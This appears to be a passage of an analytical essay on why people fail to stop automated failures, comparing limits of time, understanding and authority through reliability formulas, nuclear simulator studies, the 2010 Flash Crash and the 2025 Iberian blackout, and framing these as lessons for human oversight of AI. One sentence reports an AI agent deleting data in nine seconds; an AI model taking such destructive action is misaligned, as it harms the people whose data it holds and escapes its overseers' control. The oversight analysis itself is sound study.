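# Speed or comprehension: what limits human intervention in automated failures

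## What people must do to stop an automated failure

Human intervention in an automated system means stopping, correcting or overriding it when it goes wrong. Software and control equipment trade shares, balance power grids, route internet traffic and fly aircraft, and in most of these settings a person still has a duty to step in. Lawmakers have begun to extend that duty to artificial intelligence. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that many fields now regard such oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard.

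People responsible for stopping an automated failure may fail to do so for different reasons. The damage may be complete before anyone can reach a switch. An operator may have an hour but spend it investigating the wrong fault, or may understand the fault but spend the hour waiting for permission to act.

The choice of safeguard depends on why people fail to intervene. Automatic protection, a device or program that trips at a preset threshold without a human decision, suits a failure that finishes in a second but does little against a slow one that crosses no threshold. Better displays and more training help an operator who is chasing the wrong fault, but they do not help with the one-second failure. A standing right to halt the system is easy to grant, but an operator who believes all is well will not use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) raises the same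 concern about AI in general terms, asking whether people and institutions can recognise a dangerous process and act while intervention would still work.

### Four steps inside a window

To stop a failure, someone has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose the problem, decide what to do and do it. The diagnosis only has to be good enough to choose an action that helps.

The time required is the total time the four steps take. The time available, or intervention window, runs from the first observable sign of the failure to the point after which nobody can prevent its main harm. If the time required is longer than the window, people cannot stop the failure. Engineers have built probability formulas on this comparison. The window opens when a sign becomes observable, even if nobody notices it, so a warning that goes unread for twenty minutes leaves people twenty minutes less to act.

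Noticing an automated failure is the first step in stopping it, and can take up much of the total time. *The race to zero* (Haldane, 2011), a speech by the Bank of England's then executive director for financial stability, describes a US trading firm where an employee accidentally switched on an algorithm in 2003. The firm became insolvent in 16 seconds but took 47 minutes to realise it, about 175 times as long.

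People can sometimes shorten the sequence by using a generic mitigation, such as stopping, isolating or rolling back a system. This limits harm before anyone knows the cause, so it removes most of the diagnosis. However, some halts will turn out to be false trips, made when nothing was seriously wrong, and some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, have no safe stopped state.

### The argument from speed

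*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) makes the most quantitative case that machines now fail faster than people can respond. The researchers searched millisecond-level share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden jumps, in which a price ticked at least ten times in one direction and moved by more than 0.8 per cent in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, more than one for each trading day. For comparison, the paper puts the time a chess grandmaster needs to realise that her king is in checkmate at about 650 milliseconds, and the fastest that people in many activities can notice a cue and physically react at about one second.

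Events longer than a second followed a power law, a pattern common in market data in which larger moves grow rarer in a regular proportion. When the researchers included shorter events, the pattern broke down close to the limits of human reaction. They concluded that below those limits machines alone set prices. In the journal version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) wrote that humans "lose the ability to intervene in real time" at those speeds.

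The inference about who sets prices is weaker than the reaction-time arithmetic, because the data contain prices but not traders' identities. Johnson and colleagues accept that they might need those identities to rule out other explanations. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), a later empirical study of the same kind of event, reports that the mechanisms remain in dispute and lists the behaviour of human traders among the possible causes. But even if people start it, a crash that lasts 25 milliseconds, as one of Johnson's examples did, is over before anyone sees it.

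Haldane applied the speed argument to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices lost about $1 trillion in half an hour and then largely recovered. He said machines could now trade "far faster than humans can intervene". He thought regulators could feasibly have prevented the crash of 1987, but that in 2010 their chance to act might have passed too quickly. Johnson and Zhao disagreed in *Brave new world*, a review for the British government's Foresight project. They thought the Flash Crash took minutes and that an operator with a big enough stop button could in principle have ended it.

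The two sides hardly differ on reaction time, but they disagree about what the person has to do. More than a year after the crash, Haldane admitted that nobody had a clear explanation of it. An official who had to diagnose the crash before acting would therefore have needed more than a year, while one who only had to halt trading would have needed minutes at most. Johnson and Zhao's button, however, assumes that someone has the power to stop trading everywhere, and by then US shares were traded on more than half a dozen exchanges and other venues.

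Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applies the argument to war. His *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) examined the potential for catastrophic accidents with weapons that choose their own targets. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, he noted that nobody can intervene in milliseconds in trading, and asked whether armies might stumble into a "flash war". He had written in Foreign Policy (2018) that regulators manage the market risk with circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a share when its price moves too quickly, and that battlefields have none. Scharre is arguing by analogy, as he has no flash war to study. The strongest part of the analogy is the missing circuit breaker, since no regulator has authority over two opposing armies.

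### The argument from understanding

A second group of researchers starts from failures in which people had time to intervene but did not understand what was happening. Its founding text is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on process plants and flight decks by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator to do the rest and monitor the machine. She then showed why it is hard for a person in that position to take over.

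People must first keep watching, but even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. They must also have the skill to take over. People retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, so an operator who has watched for years may control the plant like a beginner when it fails. Operators also need a mental picture of what the process is doing and is about to do. Those who ran plants by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build it up. Someone called by an alarm to an automated plant starts without this picture and has to act on minimal information.

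An automatic controller can camouflage a growing fault by compensating for it, which keeps the readings normal until the controller can no longer correct the fault. Operators therefore see the first sign late, when they have less time left to intervene. In such cases, the shortage of time partly results from poor information.

David Woods, a human-factors engineer, and Richard Cook, an anaesthesiologist who studied medical accidents, examined real incidents in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals. They often argued that practitioners work with partial and conflicting signals, so a fault that looks obvious afterwards was hard to distinguish from other problems at the time.

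Bainbridge recognised that some failures are too fast for people to stop. When a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, she held that a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. She accepted manual shutdown where the process can safely run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For the cases in between, she proposed that operators practise responses on a simulator until the responses become automatic, to "buy time". Her worry that operators may not understand the failure applies most strongly to failures that last minutes or hours, as in August 2012, when the broker Knight Capital's software traded out of control for 45 minutes.

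### Systems that are both fast and hard to read

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) connects the arguments about speed and comprehension by sorting systems along two independent dimensions. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows quickly on another, and operators have few chances to pause or make substitutions. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, a university is complex but so loosely coupled that problems can usually wait, and a nuclear power station is both tightly coupled and complex.

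Tight coupling gives operators less time to intervene, and interactive complexity makes failures take longer to diagnose. Perrow thought that no organisation could fully prepare for a system with both properties, because tight coupling calls for central control and drilled, immediate responses, while complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to explore and improvise.

Haldane, who cites Perrow, argued that financial markets had moved in this direction as trading became faster and more fragmented. In his account of the Flash Crash, the volume of messages delayed price quotes for more than 1,000 shares by up to 35 seconds, and the same share showed different prices on different exchanges. Some traders paused or stopped because they could no longer tell what current prices were. The speed of the machines had deprived people of the information they needed to step in.

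### Who may act

Both arguments assume that somebody is entitled to intervene, but Gaube and colleagues do not. Their framework, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre, describes oversight of AI as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, which is close to the four steps above. It sets two conditions for intervening. The overseer must be capable, which means having authority, relevant skill, willingness to act, awareness of the situation and, where several people share the duty, coordination. The intervention must also be feasible, which depends on whether one is available, whether it addresses the risk, how much effort, time and money it takes, and what harm it might do.

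The distinction is useful because an organisation can satisfy one condition and neglect the other. A hospital may give an expert radiologist full authority over an AI tool that cannot be suspended, or it may have a tool with a good off switch that nobody on the night shift is allowed to use. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to an AI hiring system, they found two designated overseers and a risk that each would leave the problem to the other. Such exercises reveal gaps in an oversight plan, but they do not measure whether oversight works, and the list of conditions does not show which missing item decided the outcome of a particular failure.

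### A test for the binding limit

An analyst can test which of the three limits kept people from stopping a failure by imagining one limit relaxed, with the other two unchanged, and judging whether the main harm would still have happened.

- **Time:** the window is longer, but people have the same information and the same powers.
- **Understanding:** people have full information about the state of the system, in a form they can use, within the original window.
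- **Authority:** the person at the controls has halt authority, the recognised right to stop the system without asking anyone else, with the same time and the same information.

A limit is binding if removing it alone would have changed the outcome. When testing whether time was binding, the extra time has to be modest, because people could stop almost any failure with unlimited time. A fair rule is to count time as binding only if people were already on course for a helpful action when time ran out. Similarly, an operator who has the right to intervene on paper but expects to be punished for using it does not have a recognised right.

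In a hypothetical waterworks, a chlorine sensor sticks at a low reading at 02:00, and the control software raises the dose. The treated water collects in a tank that supplies a town, and the chlorine concentration in the tank will pass the safe limit by 02:40. The operator sees the low reading at 02:10, believes it, and goes to look for a blockage in the chlorine line. Only the duty manager may close the valve between the tank and the town, and the operator does not want to wake him for a blockage she expects to clear.

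If the operator had another half hour but the same display, she would go on looking for the blockage, and the overdosed water would still reach the town. If the display showed the dosing pump running at four times its normal rate, she would correct the dose within minutes and no harm would follow. If she had the authority to close the valve herself, she would probably do so while she searched, because she thinks the water is undisinfected. She would be wrong about the cause, but the town would be safe, though without water for a night. Understanding and authority each limit what she can do in this case, and time does not. Time would be the limit if there were no tank, because the water would reach the nearest taps in thirty seconds, too soon for her to stop it even with an accurate display and full authority.

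The test's answers are judgements about events that did not happen. With another half hour, the operator might have tested a sample by hand and found the truth. An investigator who knows the outcome will tend to think she would have, and Cook warned in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that hindsight distorts verdicts on what people should have seen. The limits of time and understanding also affect each other. Full information takes time to absorb, as Bainbridge's operators knew when they came in early, so in practice nobody can relax the limit on understanding without affecting the time available. In some failures no single change would have been enough, so the test finds no binding limit and the remedy has to combine several safeguards.

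Counting the findings of published investigations doesn't reveal how often speed or comprehension is the limit. Investigators write long reports on failures that did large and visible harm, while an operator who halts a runaway process in its third minute leaves only a log entry. The published cases therefore overstate how often people fail. They also omit very fast events that correct themselves, because these don't each get an inquiry. Johnson and colleagues found 18,520 such events in price data.

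## Calculating whether operators will act in time

Before regulators let a reactor run, they need an estimate of how often people will succeed in stopping a failure, which they cannot get from published accidents. Engineers who assess a reactor's risk combine the chances that pumps, valves and power supplies will fail. Many accident sequences also depend on whether the control-room crew acts in time, and engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate that probability. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), trace the discipline to studies of aircraft weapons in the 1950s. By 1969 the US Air Force had a technique that modelled the chance of error as a function of time.

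### A probability for each number of minutes

The best-known early method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in 1983 in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. Barbara Jean Bell's companion guide describes how, for most tasks, the analyst breaks the job into steps, gives each step a nominal error probability and adjusts it for working conditions and for the way one person's error makes another's more likely. For diagnosis, the handbook has a table of error probabilities that depend almost entirely on the time since a clear signal, usually an alarm, that something is abnormal.

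| Minutes available | Chance that the crew has not diagnosed the event |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.001 |
| 60 | 0.0001 |
| 1,500 (about a day) | 0.00001 |

Between 10 and 30 minutes, each extra ten minutes cuts the chance of failure tenfold. These figures are for a whole crew facing one abnormal event. If a second event follows closely, the handbook allows about ten more minutes to diagnose it. The true value may be ten times higher or lower up to 30 minutes, and thirty times higher or lower after that. An analyst may use the top of the range for an event the crew has not practised, and the bottom for one it knows well.

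The table rests largely on expert judgement. The measurements behind THERP were sparse, dated mostly from the 1960s and came mainly from outside the nuclear industry. Nobody could have measured the figure for 60 minutes directly, because a failure rate of one in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of trials to observe.

### Why later methods split the estimate

In a table of this kind, more time can make up for any difficulty. A later method, SPAR-H (2005), takes more conditions into account but still lets time offset them. In the SPAR-H worksheet that Kelly and Boring reproduce, the chance of a wrong diagnosis starts at 0.01, and the analyst multiplies it by a factor for each condition. The factor is 10 for barely adequate time, 50 for missing or misleading displays, and 0.01 when the time available is more than double the nominal amount and longer than half an hour.

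For a misleading display, the worksheet gives a failure probability of 0.5 with ordinary time and 0.005 with ample time. The lower figure is reasonable if the crew uses the extra time to find better evidence. But if every instrument they consult has the same error, they will spend that time acting on false information.

*LER Number 529/93-001*, the NRC's analysis of an event at the Palo Verde 2 reactor in Arizona, shows how poor information can slow operators' response. In March 1993 a tube burst in one of the plant's steam generators, where hot reactor water boils a separate supply of water. Radiation in the steam system is a normal sign of such a leak. But one radiation monitor was defective, two had alarm thresholds set too high, and the automatic safety system had cut off the monitors on the line that drains the generators. The crew also followed its procedures poorly. These problems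 delayed the diagnosis by an hour, and the crew isolated the damaged generator three hours after the rupture.

The Palo Verde crew did find the answer, so having time helped them somewhat. But a single number for "failure to diagnose within an hour" combines crews who were on the right track and ran out of time with crews who had enough time but made a mistake. An engineer could not use it to decide whether to design the plant so that accidents unfold more slowly or to repair the monitors. Analysts therefore began to estimate the two kinds of failure separately. One method from 1992 based its estimate on decision trees of causes, such as misleading indicators or an ambiguous step in a procedure, rather than on a curve of failure probability over time.

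### The two-part formula

The NRC's current approach makes the split explicit. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, gives the probability that a human action fails as

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Pt is the probability that the action takes longer than the time available. Pc is the probability that the crew makes a mistake that makes the action fail, even with enough time. The action succeeds only if neither happens, so its probability of failure is 1 − (1 − Pt)(1 − Pc).

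Both times vary, so Pt compares two probability distributions:

Pt = P(T_reqd > T_avail) = ∫ [1 − F_reqd(t)] f_avail(t) dt

Here f_avail(t) is the probability density for a window of length t, and 1 − F_reqd(t) is the chance that the crew needs longer than t. The integral adds up the chance of being too late over all possible windows.

The result depends on how time available and time required are defined. The NRC counts time available from when the plant has given the cue for action and the operators have acknowledged it, slightly after the intervention window opens. Time required runs until the plant has reached the desired state, which can be long after an operator turns a switch. If the aim is to cool a reactor below a certain temperature, time required includes the hours of cooling.

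Most crews take about the same time on a given task, but a few take much longer. The NRC therefore recommends a lognormal distribution for time required, which has a long tail that represents the slow crews. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory compared several curves with recorded completion times and found that the lognormal fitted best. For control-room actions it proposed a shape parameter, or sigma, of 0.28, which means the slowest 5% of crews take at least 1.585 times as long as the typical crew.

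In one of the NRC's examples, a crew typically needs 20 minutes to act and needs more than 24 only one time in twenty. It typically has 30 minutes available. If the time available exceeds 35 minutes one time in twenty, and both times are lognormal, then Pt, the probability that the crew needs more time than it has, is about 0.003.

To estimate Pc, the analyst considers five functions that can fail: detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, and coordination between teams. The first four roughly match the four steps of intervention. The starting probability for each function depends on how reliable the information is, how familiar the situation is and how complex the task is. Seventeen other conditions, including staffing, fatigue, poor procedures and time pressure, can then raise it. Pt is calculated for people working at a normal pace, so mistakes caused by rushing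 count towards Pc.

The formula has no separate term for authority. The NRC lists the wait for decisions to pass through an authorisation chain among the factors that lengthen time required. If a crew knows what to do but needs twenty minutes to get permission, the wait would raise Pt, and a reader of the final number might mistake this for a problem of speed. To find out whether authority is the binding limit, an analyst has to recalculate Pt without the wait.

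### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, operators at a plant face an unfamiliar fault. The time they need is lognormal with a median of 8 minutes and a sigma of 0.6, so the slowest 5% of crews need more than 21 minutes. The sigma is larger than the NRC's 0.28 because crews differ more when they have not practised a response. The window is a fixed length, and Pc is 0.3 because a display is ambiguous. A better display would cut Pc to 0.05.

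| Window (minutes) | Pt | Total failure, Pc = 0.3 | Total failure, Pc = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 60 | under 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

For the 10-minute window, the natural logarithm of 10/8 is 0.223, and dividing by 0.6 gives 0.372. A standard normal distribution has about 35 per cent of its area above that point, so Pt is 0.35. The total probability of failure is then 1 − (0.7 × 0.65), or about 0.55.

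With the ambiguous display, widening the window from 10 minutes to 20 prevents about one failure per five attempts. Widening it from 20 to 60 prevents only about one per twenty-five, because hardly any crews run out of time after the first increase. The total failure probability cannot fall below 0.30 while Pc stays at 0.3. With a 20-minute window, replacing the display cuts the total from 0.34 to 0.11, a far larger gain than forty more minutes would bring. With a five-minute window, the new display makes little difference because most crews are too slow whatever they see.

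The example simplifies by holding Pc constant. A very short window would put the operators under pressure and raise Pc. A long one might lower Pc by giving them a chance to discover a mistake, but NRC allows an analyst to count on that only if the crew can still go back and do the task correctly, some cue reveals the error, somebody is responsible for watching for it, and enough time remains.

### What crews did in simulators

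Two large studies have compared such predictions with the performance of real crews. For the International HRA Empirical Study, teams of analysts used different methods to predict how crews would perform in simulated accidents. Fourteen crews of licensed operators then handled the accidents on the Halden Reactor Project's simulator in Norway, and independent experts compared the predictions with how the crews performed. The accidents required nine operator actions after a steam generator tube rupture, the type of accident that occurred at Palo Verde, and four after a loss of the water that feeds the steam generators.

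The tube rupture came in two versions. In the plain version, crews had 20 minutes to identify and isolate the damaged generator, and one of the 14 failed. In the harder version, a break in a steam line masked the rupture and the usual radiation signals were missing. Crews had 25 minutes for this one, but seven failed.

Another action came close to testing the effect of information alone. A relief valve did not close fully, and 14 crews each had five minutes to order the closure of a second valve behind it. All seven crews whose display showed the leaking valve as closed failed, while all seven whose display showed it as open succeeded. The failure resembles the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, where operators misread a stuck valve for more than two hours.

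*The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) found strengths and weaknesses in every method, and none was clearly best. Analysts' estimates for the same action could differ by a factor of ten or more, and they tended to be too optimistic about the hardest actions. Much of the weakness lay in the qualitative analysis done before the calculations. Analysts often failed to foresee what would confuse a crew, and no formula could correct for a difficulty they had left out.

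A follow-up study used a simulator at a US nuclear plant to confirm and expand on the international findings, according to *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014). The organisers gave the same method to more than one team, which let them separate the effect of the method from that of the person using it. In the full report, *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016), teams using the same method still reached different probabilities, partly because they had pictured the crew's situation differently.

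Both studies are too small to check low probabilities. If none of 14 crews fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 19 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The experiments can show that an analyst has badly underestimated the difficulty of a task, but they cannot confirm THERP's failure probability of one in 1,000 at half an hour. Crews in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, so they probably notice faults sooner than a crew on an ordinary night shift would.

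### Rules that set a minimum time

Designers often use a minimum time instead of probabilities. An American Nuclear Society standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, sets how long a designer must allow before a safety analysis can rely on an operator's action. The allowance for diagnosis is longer for rarer and more serious events, and the designer adds time for operating the controls. German and British nuclear practice uses a simpler rule, that automatic systems should cope without the crew for the first 30 minutes after a fault.

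Chemical and oil companies apply a similar idea to alarms. In layer of protection analysis, engineers count the independent barriers between a fault and an accident. They commonly accept an operator's response to an alarm as one barrier, with a failure probability of 0.1, if the operator has at least about ten minutes to respond.

These rules work well for allocating tasks. If the window is shorter than the minimum, the designer has to provide automatic protection, much as Bainbridge proposed for failures that develop within seconds. The rules are less reliable as evidence that people will succeed when the window is longer. They assume that the alarm is distinct, a trained person is present and free to respond, a written procedure covers the case, and the controls work. In the NRC's formula, they keep Pt small but assume that Pc is low.

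A designer who applied a 30-minute rule to the invented plant would give the operators credit, although they would fail about 31 per cent of the time. The alarm rule is more cautious in one respect, because the usual credit stays at 0.1 even if the operator has several hours. Engineers who use it in effect assume that extra time cannot reduce the probability of failure below 0.1.

### Minutes as a stand-in for difficulty

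The main criticism of time-based estimates is that they often use the time available as a proxy for how difficult the problem is. Analysts could easily calculate that time from the physics of the reactor, but not how confused the crew would be. In the early 1990s critics complained that risk models treated an operator's error much like the failure of a pump. An entry might read "failure to depressurise within a certain number of minutes", with no account of what the crew had decided earlier or how the plant was behaving.

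Accidents that leave less time are often harder to handle, which is why the substitution can appear to work. An accident that leaves an hour to respond tends to develop slowly, produce several signs and match a procedure that the crew has practised. One that leaves five minutes is more likely to begin with a flood of alarms. If analysts fit a curve to such cases, they may attribute success to the extra minutes when it came from clearer evidence. The curve then fails when extra time does not bring clearer evidence, as in a slow accident with a misleading display. The Halden crews who had 25 minutes for the masked rupture faced this kind of accident.

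Time still matters, since a crew that is confused for ten minutes can recover only if the window is longer than ten minutes. The criticism of THERP's table is that it gives analysts no way to tell which kind of failure they are looking at. An analyst who suspects that the available time is a proxy for difficulty can test this as the Halden experimenters did with the relief valve, by keeping the window fixed and changing what the operators see.

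## Failures that finish before people can act

The argument that speed limits human intervention rests on failures that happen far faster than any crew can respond. A share price can jump within milliseconds, an AI agent has deleted data in nine seconds, and in April 2025 the power grids of Spain and Portugal went from ordinary readings to collapse in under 90 seconds. Nobody could have stopped these events by hand once they began, so any human intervention would have had to come in the minutes or hours before.

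### Price jumps shorter than a second

Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 price jumps, roughly fourteen per trading day. Nearly all were so short that even a trader with a perfect display and the right to halt the exchange would have acted too late. A lack of information or authority therefore cannot be what limits intervention in these cases.

It is less clear that anybody needs to stop these jumps. Each affected a single company's shares. Traders whose orders went through at the wrong moment lost money, but the market carried on. *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* suggested in 2013 that the jumps may be small fractures leading up to a bigger crash, because market volatility seemed to rise with their cumulative number. This is weak evidence, because a cumulative count can only go up, so it will correlate with anything else that rose over the same years, which include the financial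 crisis of 2008.

The cause of the jumps also affects what people could do about them. *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, which compares US data from different years, reports that the dominant role is played by liquidity, the supply of orders waiting to buy or sell near the current price. When few orders are waiting, one large order can run through ten price levels in milliseconds, with no contest between rival algorithms. The speed argument is right about the jump itself, but it leaves out the earlier decision about the order's size, when a person or firm could have split the order up or waited.

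### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash lasted long enough to show both stages. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reports that share indices were already down more than 4 per cent that day when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes. There had been signs of strain between 2:00 and 2:30 p.m., when preliminary SEC staff slides (2010) show more and more shares hitting "liquidity replenishment points", where the New York Stock Exchange slowed automatic trading because a price had moved too far.

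At 2:32 a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. The E-Mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. The group could have negotiated a single block sale or placed the orders by hand, but it used an algorithm. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the algorithm was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while a press report quoted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) put the normal time for a sale like this at up to five hours.

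The rule is safe only if high volume means many buyers. That afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts among themselves, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect. Volume rose although few new buyers had arrived, so the algorithm sold faster. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. At 9 per cent of volume, that implies roughly 30,000 contracts a minute were traded across the market.

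The regulators also counted "fundamental" traders, who want to hold a position rather than pass it on. According to figures reprinted in Mother Jones' *What caused flash crash* (2010), these sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net in those 13 minutes, while the buyers bought only about 50,000. The E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent between 2:41 and 2:45:27. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that by then, waiting orders to buy the main fund that tracks the index had shrunk to a quarter of their morning level.

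At 2:45:28 an automatic device at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, called Stop Logic, paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The IFM (2011), a futures-industry institute, explains that the device is meant to prevent a chain of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. When trading resumed, buyers came back and the price steadied, then rose. The pause was too short for anyone to diagnose the fault.

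The fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51. If it completed its order, it sold about 40,000 contracts in the six minutes after the pause, at more than twice its earlier rate, while the price was rising. That suggests the shortage of buyers did more damage than the size of the sale.

The pause applied to one contract on one exchange. From about 2:45, buyers also withdrew from many individual shares, some of which traded for as little as a penny before recovering. Regulators later introduced circuit breakers for individual shares.

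Anyone studying the waiting orders to diagnose the crash might also have been misled. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the US Department of Justice charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with fraud and market manipulation in April 2015. Shortly before the crash, he had placed thousands of E-Mini orders that he planned to cancel, which made it look as if more people wanted to sell. His orders may have contributed little to the crash, but the authorities took nearly five years to charge him over them.

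### Iberia: a morning of unstable voltage

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, a blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal left more than 50 million people without electricity. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel published a factual report in October 2025 and its conclusions in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), which summarises those conclusions, calls the blackout the first in Europe caused by excessively high voltage.

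Voltage on a grid depends largely on reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth to maintain electric and magnetic fields. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, and operators lower it by having equipment absorb the surplus. Large conventional generators can adjust how much they absorb. Shunt reactors, which are big coils, absorb a fixed amount when connected, and in Spain operators switched them by hand. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so if their output dropped, they absorbed less and the voltage rose.

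The first large voltage swings that day came at 10:30. The most detailed account of what the control room knew is the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute. Its judgements of the grid operator need some caution because two utilities that own generators, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, and EPRI wrote it before the panel's final report. The recorded phone calls it draws on are harder to dismiss. In them, operators said that the south was short of plants that could control voltage, and that the merit order, the market ranking under which the cheapest plants run first, was an obstacle to getting more. It is unclear from the recordings whether they thought they could override the merit order.

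One of the two generators scheduled to control voltage in the south-west had dropped out the night before, and the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had not scheduled a replacement. Operators made up for the shortage by switching equipment by hand more than a hundred times that morning, including one reactor in the south that they switched six times in three hours. EPRI notes that the software operators use to check for hidden risks typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, so fast switching can leave them with outdated results. EPRI did not know which of these tools the Spanish control room had.

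### Half an hour of oscillations

At 12:03, power on the Iberian grid began to swing at 0.63 hertz, about once every second and a half, and kept swinging for five minutes. According to POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), the panel traced this to power-electronic converters in one area of southern Spain. A slower swing, at 0.2 hertz, lasted from 12:19 to 12:22, as distant parts of the European grid moved against each other.

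Operators noticed both swings and acted quickly. They followed a protocol agreed by the French and Spanish grid operators, cutting exports to France and reconnecting lines inside Spain. They also changed how the direct-current link between the two countries worked, as Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* describes. The swings died down, but these measures left the lines more lightly loaded, and the voltage rose. Operators had also switched off some reactors when the voltage dipped during the swings, and did not reconnect them.

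The panel judged that the measures damped the oscillations. EPRI called them relatively ineffective because it calculated that damping was close to zero during the swings, when good practice calls for at least 5 per cent. That figure describes the grid while it was swinging and reveals little about how it behaved once the measures had taken effect. The second swing was also of a different kind from the first, so it does not prove that the response to the first had failed. EPRI's figures for the late morning are more informative. EPRI put damping at or below 1 per cent around 11:02 and again around 11:23. Operators reconnected several lines after an oscillation at 11:05 to try to improve damping.

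By 12:32 the swings had stopped and the voltage was below 420 kilovolts, within the normal range. pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) reports that the operators had no live figure for the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. Several large generators met their required level less than 75 per cent of the time, and grid operators could hardly see small rooftop solar systems. Only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected.

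### The last 80 seconds

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise as large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, and 355 MW of generation is lost |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW trips near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–18 | A further 928 MW trips in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
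| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |

In the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, each loss of generation also removed equipment that was absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and tripped the next plants. Operators still had reactors they could connect, but not by hand in time. Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on 2025 Spain, Portugal blackout* (2026) also reports that events moved too quickly to leave much room for an operational response.

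Automatic devices were fast enough, but many made matters worse. Some plant owners had set their overvoltage protection to trip below the level the rules required, so their plants disconnected too early. The grid's emergency scheme worked as intended and disconnected customers, but it was designed for a shortage of generation. When voltage is already too high, cutting demand can raise it further, and EPRI thought this may have happened that day.

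### When the window opens

In both cases, a reserve ran down slowly while the reading people watched stayed within bounds. In the market the reserve was the supply of waiting buyers, and on the grid it was the capacity to absorb reactive power. Once the reserve was nearly gone, the failure reinforced itself, as more trading made the algorithm sell more and each generator that tripped pushed the voltage closer to the next one's limit. The North American blackout of 2003 also started slowly, with lines failing for about an hour before a cascade that took minutes.

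Accounts of such failures tend to start with the cascade. The panel took 12:32:00 as the start of the incident, which makes sense for reconstructing the electrical sequence. But T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) says the root causes unfolded within seconds, and the trade publication Enlit ran a headline about "failings in milliseconds". A reader who takes these as the time available to intervene will conclude that people had no chance.

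If the window for intervention ended with the first large trip, at 12:32:57, it lasted 57 seconds from the final voltage rise, half an hour from the oscillation at 12:03, and just over two hours from the first large voltage swings. The choice of starting point greatly changes the result of the NRC's formula. For the invented crew that typically needs eight minutes, with a sigma of 0.6, Pt, the chance of running out of time, is above 0.999 with 57 seconds and about 0.014 with half an hour. With half an hour, the crew's success depends almost entirely on whether it sees that the danger is high voltage.

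A critic could object that this is hindsight. On 22 April the voltage in the south-west rose by about 20 kilovolts in under two minutes, to above 435, and two days later it fell by as much. Neither swing led to a blackout. An operator who cut off customers at every such swing, fearing a collapse, would have caused repeated false trips. This is a good objection to drastic action but a weaker one to precautions. Starting one more generator costs money but harms nobody, so an operator can justify it on much weaker evidence. A speaker at ICREPQ, a conference on renewable energy and power quality, counted the voltage instability of the preceding days as "phase 0" of the event.

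### What would have changed the outcome

The three-part test gives different answers for different stages of the same failure.

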